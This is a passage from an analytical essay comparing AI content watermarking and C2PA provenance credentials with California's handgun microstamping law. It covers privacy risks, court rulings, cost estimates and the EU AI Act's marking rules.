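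Masnick points out that the EU's code doesn't require marks on text that a model only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, and that Anthropic marks it anyway. He accepts that separating these uses would be complicated. He is less convinced by Anthropic's explanation that it had no durable way to limit the marks to Europe, because websites routinely restrict content by country. But text crosses borders more easily than website visitors do, since a paragraph written in Texas can appear in a Belgian newspaper an hour later.

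How often people are accused will depend largely on who can use the detector. Anthropic offers it to the police, fact-checkers and eligible educational organisations, and plans to widen access. A school usually knows the writer's name already, and a wrong inference about a translated essay would do the most damage there. Schools could prevent most of that harm, without any change to the watermark, by explicitly allowing translation in their rules.

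### A name that travels with the file

People have better reason to fear identification through C2PA's Content Credentials. WITNESS, a human rights group that trains people to document abuses on video, launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in Geneva on 8 July 2026. The report uses seven invented scenarios to show how the system could expose people.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a scenario about a documentary filmmaker whose distribution partners require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, e-mail address and country. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official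 recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

She used no AI. Each step is ordinary, and the C2PA coalition itself lists inadvertent disclosure among the harms that may still occur. But the scenario is hypothetical, written to show a weakness. It also doesn't describe a chilling effect, because she didn't know about the credential and so it couldn't have deterred her. A chilling effect would come later, when other filmmakers heard what had happened to her and decided not to film.

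The larger concern in the report is that a government could require journalists to register their identity with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. According to the report, this would need no change to the C2PA specifications, and the infrastructure could not distinguish such a demand from a legitimate use. A well-meaning regulator might produce the same result by mandating credentials without understanding what information they can carry. Masnick adds that many governments already make people prove their identity before viewing certain content, and sees a duty to prove it before publishing as the counterpart. Viewers may also lose anonymity, since checking a file's credentials can create a record of who viewed it.

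The World Privacy Forum's review found that some creators want their names permanently attached to their work to protect their rights, while others don't want to be identified. The specifications try to accommodate both by calling for an opt-in and letting people redact some sensitive metadata. But the Forum warns that products could override these protections, as happens to the filmmaker.

Redacted information may also remain accessible, as C2PA warns in its own study of harms. Some systems keep copies of credentials in an online store, and a program can use a watermark or similar link in the picture to look up an older copy. A photographer could delete her location from a file and leave it available in the store. In the same study, C2PA says that content should not be dismissed for lacking credentials, since some people have legitimate reasons to avoid them. This advice is not binding,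 and a platform that ranks credentialed pictures higher would put pressure on those people.

### Signing without a name

One way to address these worries is to leave personal data out of marks, as Claude's text and file marks already do. Leaving out the name isn't quite enough for C2PA, because every signature comes with a certificate, and anyone who sees the same certificate on two pictures knows they share a source. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* compares four ways to reduce this risk.

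| Method | Can viewers link two files to one signer? | Can the certificate's issuer recognise the signer? | Does it fit the current specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof added after signing | No | No | Partly |

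Google uses a new certificate for every picture on its Pixel 10 phones. This stops a stranger from linking a photographer's pictures, but the authority that issued the certificates can still recognise each one, so a court order might get it to link them. With unlinkable signatures, the holder of a credential derives a fresh proof for each file, revealing only chosen facts, such as membership of a news agency. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could establish that a trusted authority had certified the signer while hiding which certificate it was. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but current checking programs can't read the output of the zero-knowledge version.

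The filmmaker's software wrote her account details into the file in plain form. A different default setting would fix that, but better cryptography would not have helped her. Paquin's methods protect a photographer who knows the risk and wants to prove that a picture came from a real agency member without revealing which one.

### The people whom fakes deceive

Masnick doubts that AI marks are worth these drawbacks, because he thinks successful deepfakes never became as common as people feared. He argues that people mostly recognise fakes, and that it is more common for someone caught on video to claim falsely that AI made it. He underrates the harm. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. But those criminals had every reason to use tools that add no mark, so the case is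 better evidence that deepfakes cause harm than that marks would prevent it. Marks do more to help people who see ordinary fakes whose makers took no trouble to avoid them.

That viewer needs to know that the picture is artificial and rarely needs to know who made it, so a zero-bit mark serves most deceived people as well as an identifying one. The exception is the person in the picture. A woman whose classmate has generated a fake nude photograph of her already knows that it is fake. She wants to know who made it, and an identifier linked to a log might tell her. Removing identifiers from AI images would protect the dissident but make it harder for her to find out. If the company opened the log only on a judge's order and deleted it after a fixed time, she would still have a chance of finding out, and everyone else's exposure would be limited. This would do little to protect a dissident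 in a country where judges obey the government.

WITNESS supports provenance technology despite its own warnings, because its filmmakers need viewers to believe genuine footage and a good credential can help. In WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, an account of the Geneva launch, Jacobo Castellanos calls for infrastructure that "does two things at once", authenticating content and protecting the people who make it.

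### Are mandatory AI marks compelled speech?

Talley and McIntyre concerned laws that forced people to add information to their own leaflets. American courts often treat compelled speech, meaning a message that the state makes somebody convey, as strictly as censorship. They might treat a law that requires AI companies to mark images the same way.

Companies have weaker protection than pamphleteers when they describe their own products. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require factual, uncontroversial information in lawyers' advertisements, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A hidden mark identifying the system that generated a picture fits this description fairly well, and the duty to add it falls on the provider.

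But the picture may also be the user's own speech. In Kohls v. Bonta, the maker of a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice challenged a California law on deceptive election content. The law required even parody to carry a label in letters as large as the largest other text on screen. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law, finding that the label would have filled the screen and drowned out the message. He left in place a duty to announce manipulation in audio-only messages.

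An imperceptible mark can't drown out a joke, so it would survive that objection. McIntyre is a stronger objection if the payload can be traced to the user. California's AI Transparency Act requires a unique identifier but not the user's name, so a court would have to decide whether the identifier becomes a compelled signature when the company keeps a log linking it to an account. There is a good argument that it does, because an official with access to the log could learn the user's identity, which is what Ohio wanted printed on McIntyre's leaflets. The state could answer that its law doesn't require the log.

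An American user has little basis for a lawsuit over text watermarks. California's law doesn't cover text, and Anthropic's worldwide marking is a response to a European law. The First Amendment restrains American governments, not companies, so a Claude user in Ohio who objects to the watermark can cancel a subscription, as Villarroya did, but has no constitutional claim against Anthropic.

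## Microstamping laws and the lawsuits over them

California has had a microstamping statute since 2007. Gun owners and gun makers have challenged it in state and federal courts, largely because it required marking technology that nobody sold. Americans who dislike Claude's watermark have no such statute to challenge.

A marking law can go wrong in three different ways, so it has to pass three tests:

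- Authority: a body with the power to impose the mark did so openly and within constitutional limits.
- Feasibility: somebody can make and sell a product that complies, as judged by the law's own test procedure.
- Proportionality: the burden on makers, sellers and buyers is no heavier than the benefit justifies.

Printer companies had a working mark, but nobody has found a legislature that voted for it. California's legislature had the power to regulate gun sales and debated microstamping in public, but no product on the market complied with its 2007 act. Unlike that act, the EU's AI Act requires robust marks only as far as technically feasible, which reduces the risk of requiring marks that no available product can make.

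### The patent clause of 2007

California's Unsafe Handgun Act of 1999 makes it a crime punishable by up to a year in jail to make, import or sell a handgun that the state classes as unsafe. The California Department of Justice keeps a roster of models that have passed its tests, and makers and dealers may sell only those models new. In 2007 the legislature decided that new semiautomatic models would also need microstamping from at least two places inside the gun.

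One company held the patent, and lawmakers worried about a monopoly. One of the company's board members promised a royalty-free licence for pistols sold to American civilians, but the legislature still added a safeguard. The requirement would start in January 2010 only if the department certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer "unencumbered by any patent restrictions". Justice Ming Chin traced this history in a separate opinion in the California Supreme Court's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018).

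The clause was meant to protect gun makers from a patent holder, but it also helped a gun-rights group delay the law. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the group, the Calguns Foundation, had paid a $555 fee to keep the patent from lapsing. Its chairman said this was cheaper than litigation.

The department issued its certificate on 17 May 2013, under Attorney General Kamala Harris. It had reviewed only patent restrictions, and the state's lawyers conceded in 2018 that the certificate did not confirm that the technology was available. People have often read it as if it did. For example, The Smoking Gun wrote in 2025 that Harris had certified microstamping as viable.

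### What happened to new pistols

The department added no new semiautomatic model to the roster for almost ten years after that certificate. A pistol could stay on the roster without a microstamp as long as its maker paid an annual fee. But a maker that improved the pistol had to submit it as a new model with a microstamp. James Debney, then head of Smith & Wesson, told a federal court that the company would keep making its California pistols as long as it didn't change them.

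One man who sued was born without a right arm and wanted a Glock with a magazine release that works from either side. A similar Glock was on the roster, but the department decided that the different release was more than cosmetic, so even this small change required the full tests.

The roster shrank by 42%, from 1,273 handguns at the end of 2013 to 744 in March 2017, according to *Pena v. Lindley* (McKeown, 2018), a federal appeal ruling on the act. Judge Margaret McKeown thought this proved little, since makers may have stopped paying fees for their own reasons. By March 2023 the count was 832, according to Judge Cormac Carney's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023) in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. This doesn't show that choice had recovered, because the roster lists different colours and coatings of one pistol separately.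 The order also describes the second-hand trade that grew up around the roster, in which some police officers bought newer pistols under an exemption and later resold them. One plaintiff testified that such a pistol usually cost two or even three times the price of a new one in another state.

Makers had said that they could not stamp a case from two places, and in 2020 the legislature changed the law to require only one from July 2022, according to a 2023 analysis by the state Senate Committee on Public Safety. Lawmakers had apparently wanted the second mark so that a criminal could not defeat the system by changing the firing pin. Todd Lizotte, the inventor, had told the federal court that two codes on the pin itself were feasible, but a criminal could have removed both by changing the pin.

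The 2020 law also required the department to remove three older pistols from the roster, starting with the earliest listed, for every new one it added. The department was adding no pistols, so it had none to remove. The rule gave makers another reason not to introduce a compliant pistol, because adding the first one to the roster would have led to the removal of three older ones.

### Can a law require the impossible?

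The trade association NSSF sued the state after the 2013 certificate. It argued that a court could refuse to enforce the microstamping rule under a maxim in California's Civil Code of 1872, "The law never requires impossibilities". It made no constitutional claim. The trial judge ruled for the state without hearing evidence, but in 2016 an appeal court disagreed and said that NSSF could try to prove impossibility.

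The California Supreme Court reversed that decision on 28 June 2018. Since no court had heard evidence, Justice Goodwin Liu assumed that NSSF was right and nobody could make a compliant pistol. He still ruled for the state, on these steps:

1. The legislature put the maxim among rules that help courts apply the code, so it is a guide to reading statutes.
2. Courts have used it to excuse people whom lawmakers cannot have meant to catch. In 1931, for example, the court excused an irrigation district that a drainage law would have ruined.
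3. Excusing somebody from a statute is different from striking the statute down.
4. Nothing in the handgun act suggests that lawmakers wanted an exception for impossibility once the department had issued its certificate.

Chin accepted the first three steps but rejected the last. The department had looked only at patents, so its certificate could not have settled whether compliance was possible. He would have let a gun maker argue that compliance was impossible in a particular case. Chin was right about this, because the majority gave weight to an official finding that, by the state's own account, was about a different question.

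Larry Keane, NSSF's general counsel, complained that the court had misunderstood the suit, which sought only to block enforcement until makers could comply. The Star Tribune reported that the state's lawyers had called the technology "emerging" and said that lawmakers often pass laws to force industries to innovate. Lawyers call these technology-forcing statutes. Environmental law professors filed a brief supporting the state, and Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority* (2018) treated the case as a test of the legislature's power to pass such laws.

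The court held that California courts may not void a statute merely because nobody can comply with it. It expressly left open whether the microstamping rule violated the constitution and whether the department should have issued its certificate.

### Pena v. Lindley: couldn't or wouldn't?

Five weeks later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the constitutional question. Four gun buyers and two organisations, including the Calguns Foundation, had sued under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Judge McKeown and one colleague upheld the law, and Judge Jay Bybee dissented on microstamping.

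McKeown applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a state to have an important aim and a law that reasonably fits it. She chose this fairly lenient test because she thought the act's burden was light. The act restricted sales but not possession, hundreds of older pistols remained on sale, and the plaintiffs admitted that they could buy a gun suitable for self-defence. To judge the fit, she relied on the evidence before the legislature. Police made no arrest in about 45% of California's homicides, more than 60% of homicides involved handguns, and the state had evidence that microstamping would add $3 to $10 to the cost of a gun. The inventor had also demonstrated the technology to seven police departments.

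McKeown deferred to the legislature on feasibility. She wrote that makers had "chosen not to" meet the standard and compared them with the car companies that had protested for years that airbags were not ready.

Bybee accepted that an engraved pin can mark a cartridge case. He asked a narrower question, whether any pistol could pass the test that the department had written after the legislature voted. The procedure was as follows:

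1. The maker submits three pistols of the model.
2. A laboratory fires two rounds from each, then 600, then two more, and keeps the four cases from the pairs.
3. An examiner checks all twelve cases under an optical microscope.
4. Every case must carry marks in at least two places, and the complete code must be legible from those marks taken together.

A model fails if even one of its twelve cases is bad. If the pin's code were complete on 97% of cases, as the inventors reported, and each case were independent, all twelve would pass about 69% of the time. At the 54% Krivosta found, a model would pass about once in 1,600 attempts. A good second mark would supply the characters missing from the first, and Lizotte reported that his two marks together always gave the full code. But he had used both an optical microscope and a scanning electron microscope, and the procedure didn't allow the second.

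Bybee found no sign that anyone, including the department, had ever put a pistol through the procedure, and he would have sent the case back for a trial on that point. He also noted that the microstamping rule, by keeping out all new semiautomatic models, perversely kept out those with the two safety features also required of new models. These were a chamber load indicator, which shows that a cartridge is in the chamber, and a magazine disconnect, which stops the gun from firing while the magazine is out.

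McKeown replied that Bybee would turn the state into a gun manufacturer. That overstates what he asked for, since testing three pistols is not manufacturing them. The airbag comparison also helps Bybee more than she allowed, because an industry required to invent something still needs a test it can pass. In the 1972 case she cited, Chrysler v. Department of Transportation, the court agreed that regulators may require technology still in development, but sent the rule back because they had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough.

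Bybee's explanation has a weakness too. Even if makers could have complied, they had a commercial reason not to, because they could keep selling their old models. As Bybee conceded, their evidence that compliance was impossible lacked detail. The record before the two judges did not show whether makers were unable or unwilling to comply, so a trial would have been useful. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

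### Boland v. Bonta and the historical test

In June 2022 the Supreme Court discarded the test that McKeown had used. Under New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen, a state that burdens conduct covered by the Second Amendment must show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Showing that the law serves an important purpose is no longer enough.

A group of buyers and the California Rifle & Pistol Association (CRPA) brought a new case, and on 20 March 2023 Carney blocked all three requirements for new pistols. He reasoned about microstamping in this way:

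1. The Second Amendment covers buying a modern handgun for self-defence, even when older ones are on sale.
2. The state therefore needs an old law with a comparable burden and a comparable reason.
3. The state offered serial numbers and the historical rules on the gun trade that support them.
4. Makers everywhere add serial numbers easily, while no manufacturer in the world had put microstamping into production.
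5. The burdens are therefore not comparable, and the plaintiffs are likely to win.

McKeown had accepted the same comparison with serial numbers in 2018, treating a microstamp as an extension of an old method of identification. The two judges differed mainly over the burden, which McKeown assessed by the pistols buyers could still get and Carney by those they couldn't. Michael Beddow, who had read the codes in the Davis tests, also testified before Carney that the technology would need adapting to each make and model.

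Carney's objection therefore depends heavily on the lack of a microstamping product. If a ten-dollar pin fitted every common pistol, a court would find it much harder to say that microstamps burden buyers more than serial numbers do. A judge who wanted a closer historical match might still strike the law down, because police can use a microstamp to identify a gun they don't have, which they can't do with a serial number.

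On 31 March 2023 Judge Dana Sabraw, in San Diego, blocked the same requirements in a separate case, along with the rule that removed three old pistols for each new one. The state appealed both rulings, and the California Attorney General filed the *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2023) in the San Diego case in May.

According to CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit temporarily restored the two safety requirements but left the block on microstamping in place. It heard argument in August 2023, then waited for its decision in Duncan v. Bonta, which upheld California's ban on large-capacity magazines in March 2025 and probably helps the state. The plaintiffs filed the *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Supplemental Brief* (2025) that April, and by September 2026 the court had still not ruled on the appeals.

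### Twenty-five new pistols

On 3 September 2026 the department added 25 semiautomatic models to the roster: 20 from Smith & Wesson, three from SIG Sauer and two from Biofire. CRPA credits its lawsuit for the additions and warns that the roster could freeze again if the injunction ends. The injunction lifted the microstamping rule in 2023. But a state law enacted that September removed microstamping from the roster requirements and has been in force since January 2024, so ending the injunction would not bring the old rule back.

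The additions also help show whether makers were unable or unwilling to comply with the microstamping requirement. To join the roster, the new pistols needed a chamber load indicator and a magazine disconnect. Carney had found in 2023 that makers weren't building pistols with these features because the market didn't want them, but makers did build them once the features were enough to get a new pistol into California. This suggests that makers will change a design to reach Californian buyers, which makes it more likely that microstamping presented a real technical obstacle. The evidence isn't conclusive, because makers may object more to a mark that traces their customers than to a safety feature.

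### The staged law of 2023

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 452* (2023) removed microstamping from the roster. Its author said it would break a stalemate that had lasted since 2007. The bill sets out a series of steps, and its rule on sales takes effect only if the department first makes two findings.

| Step | Date in the law | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate whether microstamping is viable | 1 March 2025 | The department found it viable on 18 July 2025 |
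| Publish performance standards | 1 September 2025 | The standards are in the state's regulations |
| Accept licence applications from producers | 1 January 2026 | The department has set up an application process with laboratory tests |
| Give a grant or contract to a licensed producer | 1 July 2026 | No announcement by early August 2026 |
| Decide whether parts or pistols are available | 1 July 2027 | Pending |
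| Ban dealers from selling new unmarked pistols | 1 January 2028 | Depends on the availability finding |

A company that wants a licence sends samples to a certified laboratory, which tests them in a pistol and reports to the California Department of Justice. The grants are meant to make parts available at a reasonable cost to makers, dealers and gunsmiths. Cam Edwards, of the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, noted that the law has no penalty for missing the July 2026 date, and thought missing it would probably not cancel the mandate. He is probably right, because the 2028 rule depends on the department finding that parts are available, not on the grants. But without a funded producer, the department will find it harder to make that finding next July.

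The staged design fixes several faults of the 2007 act. The department must examine the technology as well as the patents. Producers must show that a representative sample leaves legible marks "with reasonable reliability", including after repeated firing, a test that an imperfect technology can pass. Gun makers can no longer block the system by refusing to take part, because another company can make the pins and a dealer or gunsmith can fit them. If the technology fails, the mandate never starts and the roster stays open.

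A dealer who relies in good faith on a written certificate from the maker or a gunsmith complies with the law. Otherwise, a first illegal sale carries a fine of up to $1,000. A second carries a fine of up to $5,000, and the dealer may lose their licence. A third is a crime, and the dealer loses the licence.

The new law could leave dealers short of new semiautomatic pistols to sell, a risk the old one lacked. The 2007 act applied only to new models, so shops could go on selling older designs. The 2028 rule applies to nearly every new semiautomatic pistol that a dealer sells, whatever its model, if the maker built it or the dealer received it on or after 1 January 2028. Pistols already in stock are exempt, as CAT Outdoors pointed out, but that stock will run out.

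The standard for the availability finding is also loose. The department may find either that parts are available at commercially reasonable prices or that buyers can readily get microstamping pistols. If one licensed company sold a good pin for two popular pistols and nobody made one for the rest, the department could, on a literal reading, declare that parts are available, and dealers could then sell only those two models. Beddow's testimony that each design needs its own adaptation makes this a real possibility. The department could avoid it by counting how many pistols on the roster have a matching part before it makes the finding.

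No court has ruled on the 2028 rule. Knighton, in *California Attorney General Declares Microstamping Is Viable*, hoped that the court in Boland would strike down the state's law in time, but Boland concerns the roster requirements, and Senate Bill 452 is in separate sections of the code. The Senate committee expected new challenges as long as makers decline to sell microstamping pistols. Those challenges would be stronger if microstamping parts fit only a few models, since McKeown upheld the old act partly because hundreds of older pistols were still on sale.

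### New York, New Jersey and Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia passed its own microstamping requirement, then postponed it, partly to learn from California's experience. When the requirement took effect in 2018, California still had no microstamping pistols.

New York passed its microstamping law on 6 June 2022. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services has to certify that the technology is viable before the rest of the programme starts, according to Everytown's *What Is Microstamping and How Does It Work*. Much of Senate Bill 452 came from this law, including the idea of licensing other businesses to fit the parts.

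New Jersey's law also requires a viability finding first, and the state attorney general's office made one in February 2024, 17 months before California did. Examiners there found identifiable information on every case they inspected, according to Smoking Gun's *New Jersey AG Finds Microstamping Viable*, although most of the codes were incomplete. All three states now check whether the technology works before they mandate it, which California's 2007 act did not require. But a viability finding is only a first step, and more than two years after New Jersey's, private owners in the United States still have practically no microstamping guns.

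### Is the mark worth its cost?

No step in Senate Bill 452 requires the state to determine whether microstamps would solve enough crimes to justify the mandate. The department's 2025 report acknowledged that criminals could file down the pins, but Attorney General Rob Bonta said this was not "directly relevant" to viability. He was right, but the later steps concern quality, supply and price, so they don't address the objection either.

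Supporters point to unsolved crimes. The bill's author said that California police solved only 40% of gun crimes and 55% of homicides in 2021. A code on a cartridge case could give detectives a name within hours of a drive-by shooting, where spent cases may be the only evidence. It could also reveal a buyer who supplies guns to criminals, if cases from several shootings lead back to the same person. The bill's author also said that leads from physical evidence would make investigations depend less on bias.

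Opponents answer that lawful buyers would pay for the mark while criminals would use stolen or altered guns. Knighton also worried about an owner whose marked pin breaks. The law allows a replacement, but the owner still has to find one.

Police are divided over microstamping. Many agencies have endorsed it, and the Los Angeles City Attorney's office filed briefs for the state in both of the 2018 cases. But officers are exempt from the roster, and most Californian officers carry pistols that shops can't sell to the public as new. A special agent who testified for the state in 2023 carried one himself. The head of a large police association told Carney that officers chose newer handguns because they were better and safer. The 2028 rule lists no exception for sales to police, which removes one source of resentment if the legislature leaves it that way.

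A rough calculation shows how much depends on price. In a state with 1,000 homicides and 500,000 new pistols a year, if 600 of the killings involve handguns and police make no arrest in 45% of those, 270 remain unsolved. Ten years into a mandate, using the earlier assumptions about marked guns, careless shooters and legible codes, police would recover a full code in about 47 of those 270 cases.

At $10 per pistol, the state's higher estimate, buyers would pay $5 million a year, or about $106,000 per code. At the industry's quoted price of $200, the cost would be over $2 million per code. Maryland's failed database of cartridge cases cost about $190,000 per match. Counting codes from non-fatal shootings would lower the cost per code, while the years of waiting for marked guns to spread would raise it. Many codes would also lead only to someone whose gun had been stolen. The mandate could be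 reasonable at $10 per pistol but would be very hard to defend at $200, so the department's finding on "commercially reasonable prices" matters more than its finding on viability.

### Trust after ten years without a product

The 2007 act gave each side reason to distrust the other. Gun owners saw the state certify a technology that no shop sold, defend the rule in court while declining to show that anyone could meet it, and exempt its own officers. Many concluded that the aim was to stop handgun sales. After the 2018 ruling, Keane said that no new semiautomatic models would reach the California market, according to Government Technology. He was right until the federal courts intervened.

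Supporters also had reason to doubt the industry's claim that compliance was impossible. Keane told the court that he knew of no maker that had tried. Everytown, a gun-control group, writes that makers have admitted in court filings that engraving the firing pin is technically feasible. Smith & Wesson and Ruger, however, told the Ninth Circuit that they could not meet California's regulations. Both statements can be true, because engraving a code on a pin is much easier than getting it through the department's old test.

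The test would have cost little. In 2013, three pistols with engraved pins and about 1,800 rounds of ammunition would have shown whether those guns could pass, but neither the state nor the makers ran the test. The department's small 2025 study partly filled this gap.

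## AI marking laws and control of detectors and records

California's microstamping law stalled for years because no shop sold a pistol that complied. AI companies can already mark most of what their systems produce, so the laws that now require marking raise a different problem, which is control. Control over a mark comes down to three questions:

- Who can read the mark?
- Who holds the records behind it?
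- Who can compel the holders of the detector or the records to use them?

No public rule ever governed who controlled the detectors and records for printers. Manufacturers gave the police the BITMAP program for matching dots to a maker, but companies kept the sales records and decided which requests to answer.

Different people can control the detector and the records. An outsider who decodes the number in a Paint picture can't look it up, because any record is on Microsoft's servers. Anthropic controls the detector for Claude's text watermark, but the mark doesn't point to any record. A company that has both the only detector and a log linking each number to an account can identify its users whenever it likes, and so can a government with power over that company.

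### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that offer an AI system under their own name, to ensure that its synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A separate paragraph requires people who use AI professionally to put visible labels on deepfakes.

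The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detection as two halves of one duty. A company that marks everything but gives nobody the means to find the marks doesn't comply. The guidelines also define the four qualities that the Act demands, as far as they are technically feasible:

- Effective: the marks and detectors let people distinguish the system's output from other content.
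- Reliable: they do so accurately under normal conditions.
- Robust: they still do so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: detection works across different companies' systems.

The duty has many exceptions. Source code, very short outputs such as image captions, messages between machines, corrected spelling and translations need no mark, but summaries do. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

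The Act also applies to companies outside Europe if people use their systems' output there. The AI researcher Raschka, who shares Masnick's doubts about worldwide marking, considers the regulation very strict. The Act has changed the text even for users in Ohio, who cannot vote on it.

### What companies promise in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the engineering open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June, fills in much of the detail. A provider that signs it commits to the following:

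1. It puts two marks on images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.
2. It watermarks free-form text, such as a chat reply, which can't carry metadata. Texts under 200 tokens are exempt.
3. It offers a free detector for every kind of mark it uses.
4. It tests the marks and detectors before release and regularly afterwards, and shows regulators the documents if they ask.
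5. It makes its detector work with those of other companies by 2 February 2027.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out in its guidance to publishers that only C2PA meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata, though the Code doesn't name it. C2PA, a private coalition's standard, has therefore become in practice the way to comply with that part of the law.

A token is a word or a piece of one, so 200 tokens is roughly 150 English words. With the simplified watermark used earlier, one check per token and a 60% hit rate, texts of that length have an average z-score of about 2.8, so a detector with a threshold of 3 would miss more than half of them. The drafters recognised that watermarks in free-form text may be less reliable, so they let companies restrict the text detector to verified experts.

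The fifth commitment addresses the problem that someone who sees a suspicious picture today may have to try one company's detector after another. This takes effort and increases the chance of a false match. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag one genuine picture in a thousand, about 2% of genuine pictures will be flagged by at least one. The Code suggests a shared detector, a common way of passing queries between detectors, or a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost would reduce the number of tests, but it would also show an attacker which company's mark to remove.

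### Personal data, logs and uploads

The Code encourages companies to record the system's name, the provider and the time in the metadata, and to leave out privacy-sensitive information. Companies may include such information, within the limits of data protection law, if it is strictly necessary or the user asks them to. The Code recommends a separate field for it, so that people can delete a name and keep the AI label. This rule would not have helped the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario, because she used no AI and the Code covers only AI content.

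Companies may also keep fingerprints or logs as an extra way to detect their AI's output. A fingerprint is a compact description of a picture or recording that a company can look up later. A log is a copy of the output itself, usually text. If Anthropic kept a log, it could check whether Claude wrote a quoted sentence that is far too short for a watermark test, but it would also have a searchable store of what Claude had written for every user.

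Signatories who choose logging must log only outputs, publish their policy to users, let users control how long the data is kept, and delete it once it has served its purpose. The drafters added that this does not create a general duty to record prompts. But the limits apply to logs that companies keep for detecting AI content. A log kept to prevent abuse, like the one Microsoft describes for Paint, appears to fall outside them, so only general data protection law would apply to it.

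A detector can also collect information. If a reporter pastes a leaked memo into a company's online detector to find out whether it is genuine, the company then has the memo and may know who is investigating it. The Code therefore requires signatories to delete submitted content immediately after the test, and to use it only for detection and a few related purposes, such as preventing abuse. Users can also ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, which would help a student prove later what the detector reported.

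### Signatories and legal status

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July, as did the AI Board, which represents the member states, on 9 July. Signatories can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, though regulators can still investigate them. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says these companies should expect more requests for information and may have to compare their own measures with the Code's.

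About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. Amazon, Midjourney and DeepSeek were not on the list, so the Code's limits on logs and uploads don't bind them, though their absence doesn't show that they break the law.

### Since the transition ended

The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. People can still remove marks or run unmarked models at home, so Gábor (2026) was too hopeful in telling Hungarian readers, in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*, that trickery with AI was over.

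Anthropic has extended its text watermark to older models and now lists 19 Claude models that use it, going back to Opus 3. Anthropic says image files from Claude get a credential but no mark in the pixels. Under the Code, image files should normally have both, so Anthropic may have to show that an exception applies or that one mark is enough.

A company that breaks the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as Claude, and national authorities handle most others. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. No fine for missing marks was publicly known by 5 December, three days after the full duty took effect.

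On the same day, the EU also began to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For the woman whose classmate faked a nude photograph of her, banning the tool may help more than a mark, provided the authorities can reach the people who offer it.

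Nobody yet knows who is liable if a user strips a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads it. The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether regulators would pursue the AI provider for a failed mark or the platform for carrying the picture.

### Does the law require an identifying mark?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the marking duty concerns how content was made, regardless of who made it, and "information related to the creator of the content should not be processed" for marking or detection. This is the clearest official statement against marks that identify creators in any of the four legal systems compared here.

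It still leaves a gap, because a company could put a unique number in every picture, keep a log linking the numbers to accounts, and argue that the log is for security rather than marking. A data protection authority could reject that argument, because European law bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need, but somebody would first have to find out that the log exists.

California took another approach, although State Senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the state's legislation, according to Maxwell (2026) in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*. The AI Transparency Act that took effect in August required a unique identifier in the hidden disclosure. It also required providers to offer a free detection tool that reported which system made the content and withheld "personal provenance data" (TechInformed).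 Providers could not collect personal information from the tool's users unless those users agreed to give feedback.

The definition of personal provenance data, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, covers personal information and any unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The compulsory identifier seems to fit this definition whenever the provider keeps a log of accounts. On that reading, California made companies embed a number that their own public tools had to hide. The rule protected users from strangers but not from the company or an official who could get the log.

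Gonzalez (2026) reported in mid-August, in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, that some companies' detection tools were missing. California then rewrote the act through Senate Bill 1000, which took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users and now covers any that is publicly accessible in the state. An earlier version of the bill, which a committee of the California Assembly analysed, dropped the term "personal provenance data". Without that category, users' privacy would depend on whatever rule replaced it.

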